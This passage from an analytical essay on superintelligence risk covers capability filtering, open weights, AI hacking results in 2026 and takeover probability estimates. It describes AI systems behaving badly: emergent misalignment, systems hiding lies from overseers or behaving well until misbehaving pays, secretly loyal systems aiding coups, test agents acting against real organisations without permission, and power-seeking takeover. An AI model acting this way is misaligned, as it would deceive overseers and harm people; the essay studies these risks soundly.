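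Luuk's simulations model a researcher who has to test ideas one at a time. Greater intelligence improves the choice of idea but doesn't shorten the test. When each test was as slow as a physical experiment, even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to discover everything, compared with 9.4 when tests ran at digital speed. A very intelligent system may therefore need a long time to learn a missing fact about a virus, because it has to grow something in a laboratory, but only a short time to find a missing trick for breaking into computers, because it can try thousands of variations on a computer of its own.

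### Skills that attack and defence share

Filtering works only if developers can tell dangerous material from useful material, and with software they often can't. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and usually tests the repair by running the attack again. A model without those skills would be no use to the people who maintain hospital computers. Removing only the last steps, such as turning a flaw into a working attack, would leave the model more useful to defenders, but any good programmer can learn those steps from the earlier ones.

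Dangerous and useful knowledge are somewhat easier to separate in biology, but they still overlap. For example, the exam that O'Brien and colleagues used covers which viruses are best at carrying genes into cells, which doctors need to know for gene therapy. The medical knowledge that Rathi and Radford removed is even more clearly useful, since few customers would want an assistant that knew no medicine. They chose it because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their result shows that filtering can work, but not that it always leaves most useful abilities intact.

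### When narrow training changes everything

Developers who add or remove one skill may also change how a model behaves in general. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

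Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The skill of writing insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the change. The model seems to have learned from the deception what sort of assistant it was supposed to be, and behaved that way on other subjects.

This is a problem for the idea that developers can adjust one behaviour at a time, but less of a problem for the idea that they can separate capabilities. The classroom version suggests that a model can learn a dangerous skill without acquiring a bad character. Removing knowledge can also leave good behaviour intact. Some earlier studies found that models which saw less toxic text were harder to train to refuse toxic requests. But when Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine, their filtered models responded better to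 refusal training than an ordinary model did.

### Which capabilities look separable

Specialist facts are the best candidates for removal. Developers can recognise the text that contains them, most users never need them, and a model that lacks them can't easily work them out. Planning, programming and persuasion fail on nearly every count:

| Capability | Can developers find the text that teaches it? | Who else needs it? | How could a model regain it? | Separable? |
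|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory details of dangerous viruses | Mostly | Some biologists and doctors | From supplied papers, more training or slow experiments | Largely, for a time |
| Medicine | Mostly | Almost everyone | From supplied documents or more training | Yes, at a high price |
| Finding software flaws | In part | Everyone who maintains software | By practising on a computer | Hardly |
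| Planning | No | Anyone who gives the model a long job | From nearly any long task | No |
| Persuasion | No | Teachers, doctors, negotiators | From conversations with people | No |

A list of forbidden words could not filter out the texts that teach planning, because recipes, novels and repair manuals all teach it. Persuasion is just as widespread. A doctor calming a patient before an operation uses much the same skill as a fraudster calming a victim before a bank transfer. Customers also pay for these abilities, and training models for long and difficult work strengthens them.

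Developers may still have some control over how far such skills develop. If the contingent view is even partly right, a model that writes well will be fairly persuasive without special effort, but a vastly superhuman persuader might need practice on large numbers of people, which a company could decline to provide. This is less reassuring for programming, because the same practice makes a model both valuable and dangerous.

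A system could know nothing about virology and still be a superintelligence, since the definition requires superhuman ability at *nearly* all tasks. Such a system would be safer to release to the public. But the abilities a system would most need to gain power over people, such as strategy, hacking and persuasion, are among those that developers know least about how to leave out.

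## What happens when superhuman capabilities are widely available

Even if any model that writes good software is also good at hacking, its developer can still decide who uses it. A company may keep a model to itself, share it with selected organisations, or sell access to anyone while refusing some requests. It may also publish the model's weights (its parameters), so that anyone can download and run a copy. A company can't undo publication. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that the developer also can't monitor what people do with their copies.

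Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" would give billions of people access to superhuman abilities. Whether someone thinks this would make the world safer depends on which risks worry them most.

### The case for spreading capabilities

If a single company or state holds a superhuman capability, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and everyone else must rely on it to behave well. If many hold the capability, they can resist one another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares AI to the early web, which one company tried to control before an open community stopped it. Open models also serve people companies ignore. For example, a New Zealand broadcaster has built speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market.

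In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that no state or company can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because none can know what its rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would go. He adds that AI could make everyone so much richer that fighting for a larger share would be a bad gamble. He assumes that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so each doubling adds as much value as the last.

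Suppose a country holds half of the world's resources, and cooperation would multiply the total by a thousand. Cooperating is then worth ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 to that country. Seizing 90 percent of the larger total would add only ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.6. If a failed attempt would cost the country the whole expansion, the attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above

6.9 / (6.9 + 0.6) ≈ 0.92

or 92 percent. Drexler admits that abundance does not provide security, since a rich neighbour can still attack. He therefore also wants states to verify one another's intentions and to deploy defensive systems on a huge scale. His argument applies best to governments, which have a lot to lose. It has little force against a cult that wants the world to end.

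Wide access also helps defenders. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Paul Chichester of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the government was using AI to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). This means speeding up technologies that make people harder to attack, preferably ones that don't need a central authority. Buterin's examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to conquer, which helped it keep a decentralised government, and Buterin hopes technology can give other places a similar advantage.

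Defensive acceleration supports speeding up defensive technologies, not releasing everything. It therefore requires people to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones, which is easy for air filters but very hard for a model that finds software flaws.

### The case against

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need materials that are very hard to make. If anyone could have built them from common materials, cities might not have survived.

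Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome mass destruction. Bostrom proposes much more effective policing and global governance, and acknowledges that a tyrant could use both. People who support wide access because they fear concentrated power will dislike these remedies as much as the problem. But if the hypothesis is true, spreading capabilities may eventually force them to choose between the remedies and a very high risk of devastation.

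The physicist Michael Nielsen explores the same worry. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether anyone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks that science will probably find one eventually under present institutions, and that superintelligence would bring the day closer. (Nielsen defines superintelligence by how quickly a system can learn to outperform people, rather than by what it can already do.)

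An obedient superintelligence would not remove this danger. Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to acquire weapons to kill nearly everyone. A perfectly aligned system working for such a group could do enormous damage. This route to catastrophe requires almost none of the assumptions behind the classic warnings. The user supplies the goal, so the system needs no goals of its own, and it does not have to act together with other systems.

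History gives some reason for optimism. Nielsen points out that science has greatly increased what individuals can do over the past four centuries, yet violence has fallen because norms and institutions also improved. It is uncertain whether norms and institutions will keep up, partly because markets don't supply some kinds of safety. The order of inventions also matters, since a disease that would devastate one population may do little to one that is already immune.

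Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed example of a recipe for ruin. Nielsen replies that any recipe people can already describe did not take superhuman intelligence to find. This argument explains why the lack of examples is weak evidence of safety, but the argument is not itself evidence of danger.

### Ten thousand holders

A simple calculation shows how small individual risks add up. Suppose 10,000 people or organisations hold a dangerous capability, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If their actions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

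1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 percent. Over ten years it is 63 percent. More generally, with N holders, a yearly chance p that each attempts or accidentally starts a catastrophe, and a defence that stops a share d of them, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^N

The table keeps p at 1 in 100,000.

| Holders | No defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
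| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

If ten times as many people have superhuman capabilities, defences must let through a tenth as many catastrophes per person just to keep the risk the same. Wide access is therefore safe only if defences improve at least as fast as access spreads. The people who gain access may help improve them. When one programmer fixes a widely used program, everyone who installs the fix benefits. But a million people with expert knowledge of virology would not produce vaccines a thousand times as fast as a thousand people would.

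The calculation's least realistic assumption is that all holders are alike. Suppose 9,999 of the 10,000 holders would never cause a catastrophe, while the other has a 10 percent chance of doing so each year. The average is still 1 in 100,000 and the total risk is about the same, but excluding that one holder would eliminate it. Vetting can therefore reduce risk more than simply limiting the number of holders, but it requires knowing whom to exclude and isn't possible when the capability is a file anyone can download.

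Well-meaning users of these capabilities can have accidents too. AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

### How the balance between attack and defence can shift

The offence–defence balance describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent an attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides get more of a technology. It finds that the increase can help the attacker at first and the defender later.

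Defenders can benefit when both sides' capabilities grow equally. For example, if a border has 100 mountain passes and each army has ten units of troops, the invader can go through an unguarded pass. If both armies grow tenfold, the defender can guard every pass.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

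N · p(1 − p)

This rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls towards zero. In practice, though, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the repair. If only a share u of the defender's repairs arrive in time, the expected number becomes

N · p(1 − up)

The table compares the two cases for a program with 20 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every repair arrives in time | Usable flaws if one repair in five is late |
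|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 4.1 |

Very capable AI leaves the attacker with almost no flaws to exploit if every repair arrives in time, but if a fifth of repairs are late, the attacker still has about four to choose from, however good the defender's AI is. Optimism about defence therefore depends both on what the best model can find and on how quickly hospitals and small firms update their computers.

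The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first can fix most of what the attacker would later find. This is the main argument for staged access, in which developers give a model to defenders before anyone else.

Even if defenders won completely in software, attackers could still use other methods. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still matter, such as the use of corrupt insiders.

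### Hacking in 2026

Hacking is the clearest case so far of companies releasing a dangerous superhuman capability in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

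Within weeks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level of hacking skill, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI saw hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. One company's caution can therefore delay wide access only until another company catches up, even if that company wasn't trying to improve its model's hacking.

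On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Most customers could use nearly all of the new ability, while Anthropic tried to withhold the dangerous part.

Defenders used their head start. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as late as 22 September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks.

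Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. They worked faster and at lower cost than human attackers without such tools. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing what attackers want.

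Whether a month looks like a success or a failure for security can depend on whether one counts the repairs or the attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered those risks after a run of critical flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert thought the strain on emergency security teams suggested the system was working, but expected the surge in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

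The December results raised the stakes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with much stronger security than the April one and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
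|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to resist AI for much longer. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the "Critical" level of its safety rules. That level covers models that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

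The events of 2026 are encouraging but incomplete evidence for staged access. Defenders fixed many weaknesses before attacks increased. The increase came from attackers exploiting old weaknesses, often with cheap models, so withholding the best models could not have prevented most of it. But for nearly all of that time, attackers had no open model as good at hacking as those companies were withholding.

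### How long a head start lasts

Open-weight models are a few months behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their general ability on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between what exists and what anyone can download is probably wider.

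The lag in hacking seems somewhat longer. In July, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reached a similar figure with a different index. Open models have since matched the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in the spring, which was still uncertain in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, was about as good as a closed model from June, though neither completed AISI's hardest network.

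Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a figure that helps to show what a few months are worth. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

times as long. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skill, and remove its safeguards, between about March and June 2027. It could happen sooner, because AISI was already publishing tests of the older GPT-6 Astra in September.

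Staged access can continue after an open model catches up, because by then defenders may have a better one. They could keep a lead of several months indefinitely, as long as they use each new model promptly and people install the repairs before the next open model arrives. But publishing a repair starts a race between users installing it and attackers using it to develop an attack. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open model could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

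A few months' delay would help much less with a capability that people can't defend against quickly. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. In such cases, staged access would only postpone the danger, unless governments used the delay to prevent the release of open models with that capability. Mozilla reports that politicians in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

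The same lag would matter far more in a faster takeoff. At the rate AISI estimated, a developer with a six-month lead has models that can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as its followers' models can. If progress became five times as fast and followers stayed six months behind, the leader's models could complete tasks more than 80 times as long. Open models would then do little to stop the leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

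### Which risks fall and which rise

Wide access to superhuman capabilities makes domination less likely but destruction more likely. A would-be ruler has to overcome everyone else, which is harder when they have these capabilities too. Someone who wants to destroy needs only one attack to succeed, so each additional person with access adds to the danger.

| Risk | With wider access | Depends mainly on |
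|---|---|---|
| One company or state dominates the rest | Falls | Whether the others also have enough chips |
| A small group causes a catastrophe | Rises | Who the holders are, and whether defence is fast enough |
| Criminals break into ordinary organisations | Rises at first, may fall later | How quickly people install repairs |
| A misaligned AI system takes over | Could go either way | Whether other systems would oppose it or join it |

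Open models may reduce the risk of domination less than their advocates hope. Someone who downloads a model gets its abilities but not the data centre needed to run a million copies. A company with far more chips could still overpower millions of people who each run one copy. Open weights therefore spread the power to do harm more evenly than the power to resist a government.

For most capabilities, the sensible compromise is to spread the protection before the capability. Glasswing did this by letting people install safer software without giving them the model that had found the flaws. The same approach could distribute vaccines without distributing the ability to design viruses. However, it leaves the original holder of the capability in charge and able to stop sharing at any time.

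Waiting to release a model widely is often the cautious choice, since a company can widen access later but can't recall weights it has published. But the decision to wait is reversible only while the company is willing to share the model or others can force it to. If the company gains a decisive strategic advantage while it waits, the chance to disperse power may be permanently lost.

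## How the definition changes estimates of misalignment and takeover

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe run from about zero to nearly 100 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) places the AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton at the bottom and middle of the range, and Yudkowsky near the top. These experts may be estimating different things, because "doom" can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. "Superintelligence" is also ambiguous. Someone who takes it to mean a single, very fast agent with its own goals will think a takeover more likely than someone who takes it to mean only a level of ability.

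### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe, which he defined loosely as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. The estimate covers what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He split the argument into premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

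| Premise | Probability | Product so far | What it assumes about the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Agency, by definition |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Agency is useful for work that people want done |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Their goals can go wrong |
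| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Their goals give them reasons to seek power |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | Neither unity nor speed, though both would help the systems |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Little; it depends on what kind of future the systems would create |

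Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He was unsure of these figures. Using his lowest plausible value for every premise gave about 1 percent, and using his highest gave about 40 percent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

This argument depends on the systems being agents, which Carlsmith states explicitly in the first premise. He does not require them to act as one, and the $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is the total from all of them. He compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in the world's future even though no single human or institution rules it.

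Carlsmith distinguishes five ideas about takeoff that people often conflate, and his argument assumes none of them. The five are that progress will be rapid, that it will break with past trends, that it will leave one group far ahead, that AI will speed up its own development, and that a particular system will repeatedly improve itself. A slow takeoff would give people more time to notice weaker systems misbehaving, but he doubts that such warnings would be enough. Punishing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also be better at behaving well until they can gain by misbehaving. Some companies may continue despite the warnings, as governments did with climate change for decades after scientists began to agree about it.

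Because APS systems can fall short of superintelligence, the first premise is easier to satisfy, and the fifth harder, than if the argument required superintelligence. In general, people are less likely to build a system that meets a stricter definition, but such a system is more likely to be capable of taking over. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system able to outthink all of humanity has a 20 percent chance of existing and a 50 percent chance of taking over if it does. A merely superhuman system might have an 80 percent chance of existing and a 12.5 percent chance of taking over if it does. In both cases, the overall chance of takeover is 10 percent. Two people who define superintelligence differently can therefore disagree about the risk "given superintelligence" while agreeing about the overall risk.

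Carlsmith's first two premises look much safer than they did in 2021. Companies now sell agents to the mass market, and models have broken into a hardened test network without help. Someone who treats both premises as certain and keeps his other four figures gets

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or nearly 10 percent. The other figures should probably change too. Carlsmith thought that fifty years was a long time in which to learn how to control AI systems' goals, and systems that arrive decades before 2070 leave much less of it.

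### Three answers from one set of figures

An invented example shows how much can depend on what the word includes. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that someone builds a superintelligence, a 0.4 chance that it is misaligned, and a 0.5 chance that a misaligned superintelligence succeeds in taking over. If "superintelligence" already implies agency, unity and speed, the chance of a takeover is

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16

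or 16 percent. A sceptic replies that the word implies only ability. The sceptic gives the system a 0.7 chance of having agency, a 0.4 chance of acting as one and a 0.3 chance of being too fast for people to respond, and treats these as independent:

0.16 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.013

The risk has fallen to 1.3 percent, a twelfth of what it was. A defender of the classic argument answers that the three properties tend to occur together. A company that automates its own research, for instance, would probably get capable agents, thousands of copies of one design and faster progress all at once. If the chance of having all three is 0.5, the result is

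0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08

or 8 percent.

The defender can't reach 8 percent just by pointing out that the properties are linked. The chance of having all three can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so if the chance of speed is 0.3, the joint chance is at most 0.3 and the risk is at most 4.8 percent. To get a joint chance of 0.5, the defender must also think that unity and speed are more likely than the sceptic does. For example, the chance of agency might be 0.7, the chance of unity given agency 0.85, and the chance of speed given both 0.84. Each of these is a claim about how companies will build AI, and each needs evidence.

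The sceptic's calculation also has a flaw, because it treats unity and speed as indispensable. Agency is indispensable here, since a system without goals can't pursue the wrong ones. But misaligned agents that are slow or divided might still win sometimes. Suppose they succeed one time in ten, while unified and fast ones succeed half the time. On the sceptic's figures, unity and speed occur together with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the risk is

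0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.1) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percent. About three fifths of this comes from systems that lack unity, speed or both, which the sceptic had counted as harmless.

Current writing does not always make clear which assumptions an estimate should include. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines superintelligence by ability, perhaps as far beyond ours as ours is beyond that of frogs or fieldmice. It argues separately for rapid development, citing AI's growing role in AI research, and allows that superintelligence might develop slowly. But it describes the danger as losing control of the future to "agents far more intelligent than we are". Anyone estimating the probability of that danger has to decide whether the estimate already accounts for the chance that a superintelligence would be an agent.

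### Losing control without a single machine

Picturing a single rebellious machine leaves out several other ways people could lose control, such as a takeover by many systems that coordinate loosely or not at all. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be precarious if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways while doing most of the world's science and producing most of its economic growth. These systems could compete with one another and still leave people without control. A training flaw shared by many systems would make this more likely, because they would tend to fail in the same way.

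People could also use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a very small group, or even one person, could do this in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey. Leaders could replace them with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. The head of an AI project could also train systems to be secretly loyal, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the systems they help build. A few people might also have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons. They might not need to control a whole army, since some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

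Such a coup requires agents that can carry out long plans, but they need no goals of their own because they act together under a single human command. Speed matters mainly because it can put one group far ahead of everyone who might stop it. Better alignment could increase this danger if "aligned" means that a system does whatever the person in charge wants.

A coup of this kind is not an AI takeover, because humans end up in control, and Carlsmith leaves it out of his estimate. The distinction is not always clear, because AI systems might help someone seize a country, keep that person in office while a human ruler is useful to them, and take control later. Two people who agree on what would happen could still disagree about whether to call it a takeover.

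*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower route, in which people lose influence over society through small steps that each seem reasonable. People have influence partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI did most of this work, those in charge would have less reason to listen to everyone else. A firm might replace its managers because AI is cheaper, and its rivals would then have to follow. This could happen even if every system did just what its owner asked. It would not require a sudden jump in ability, and the systems would not need to be hostile, share a goal or answer to one command.

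*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for sharing an assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. This is a fair point, because a slow process has more time in which something can stop it. If war, regulation or public anger had a 3 percent chance each year of halting the process for good, the chance that it would run for 40 years is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

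or 30 percent. Gradual disempowerment avoids the assumption of speed but has to assume persistence.

Competition over superintelligence could also do great harm before anyone builds it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities, unlike planes or missiles, are hard to count, so rival countries may disagree about who is ahead. A government that believes superintelligence is close and would be decisive may fear that a rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. That fear may make it quicker to attack in a crisis, even if it is unfounded.

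These routes can undo much of the reduction that the sceptic achieved by separating the assumptions. Suppose that, besides the 3.3 percent risk of a takeover by misaligned agents, there is a 2 percent chance of a permanent AI-enabled coup and a 3 percent chance of gradual disempowerment. If the three are independent, the chance that most people permanently lose control in at least one of these ways is

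1 − (1 − 0.033)(1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.081

or about 8 percent. They are not really independent. A coup depends on AI that reliably obeys its leader, so it becomes more likely if researchers solve part of the alignment problem. A successful coup might also end the race that makes a misaligned takeover likely.

### Which definition each threat needs

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts risks by features such as whether humans or AI systems cause the harm, whether anyone intends it, and whether it comes from one agent or several interacting ones. A bioweapon attack, for example, is an intentional human act that requires only one capable model. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately because they combine these features differently.

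The table applies the same approach to the assumptions behind "superintelligence". The second column gives the least demanding kind of AI that would be enough for each threat.

| Threat | AI that would be enough | Agency | Unity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system takes over | One that can defeat everyone who resists | Yes, with lasting goals | Yes | Usually, to gain a large lead |
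| Many misaligned systems take over | APS systems | Yes | Only in part: similar flaws or a shared opportunity | Makes it easier |
| A few people seize power | AI that is superhuman at planning, hacking or weapons design | To carry out orders | Yes, through a single command | Helps them get ahead of rivals |
| People gradually lose influence | AGI that is cheaper than human workers | In ordinary jobs | No | No, but progress must continue |
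| A small group releases a biological weapon | AI that is superhuman in one field | No | No | No |
| Rival countries go to war over AI | None, if leaders believe that superintelligence is near | No | No | Only the fear of it |

Only the threat of a single rebellious machine requires everything that people tend to read into "superintelligence". Showing that a unified, self-directed machine is unlikely is therefore a good reason to worry less about that threat, but very little reason to worry less about biological weapons or war. Likewise, a long list of other dangers doesn't make a single rebellious machine more likely.

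### Do long chains make estimates too low?

Breaking a risk into steps can also introduce errors. In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky described the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a person lists many stages that an event must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. His example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. Trump had passed the first four stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote. By Silver's figures, he then had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two. The chance implied by prediction markets was 74 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

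Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. First, they forget to condition each probability on the earlier stages, or they adjust it too little. Someone who imagines Trump winning the first four contests should also imagine a world in which he is a much stronger candidate than expected. Second, they overlook other routes to the same result, so they treat optional stages as necessary. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. Over ten stages, using 0.8 for each instead of 0.95 lowers the final estimate from 60 percent to 11 percent.

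The sceptic's estimate of 1.3 percent is open to all three criticisms because the sceptic treated agency, unity and speed as independent, assumed that a takeover required all of them, and chose moderate figures throughout.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection. His probabilities are conditional, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit all six premises. He also restated the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is 4.6 percent, so the number of premises seems to have made little difference. He admits this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He adds that using fewer premises is also risky, since a single premise can contain several unstated claims that all have to be true.

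The programmer Jeff Kaufman objected to the word "fallacy". He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky had called the estimate an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. Before anyone called the method a fallacy, he wanted to see how often it had failed. In the discussion that followed, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest, recalled that the best forecasters there had used the method all the time.

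Kaufman has the stronger argument about method. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and a long chain is sometimes an accurate description of what has to happen. Yudkowsky's list is most useful as a set of errors to look for. But multiplying correctly doesn't make the component probabilities accurate. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives combinations of four component probabilities that match the totals various experts have given, and calls them rough guesses. If components can be chosen to produce either a very low total or a very high one, being able to break a total into components is no evidence that it is right.

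### Do lists of routes make estimates too high?

Psychologists have found an opposite bias. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed, in what they called support theory, that people judge how probable a description is by how much evidence it brings to mind. "A natural cause of death" and "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" describe the same event, but people judge the longer description more likely because it brings more evidence to mind.

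Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 percent. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22 percent for heart disease, 18 for cancer and 33 for other natural causes, a total of 73 percent. Doctors showed the same tendency in a study published the following year. Some read about a patient with abdominal pain and gave a 50 percent chance to anything other than two named diagnoses. Others saw three more diagnoses listed separately, and their figures for those three and the remaining possibilities totaled 69 percent.

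People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people looked at a diagram of reasons a car might not start and assigned 7.8 percent to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. They should have assigned 46.8 percent to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14 percent.

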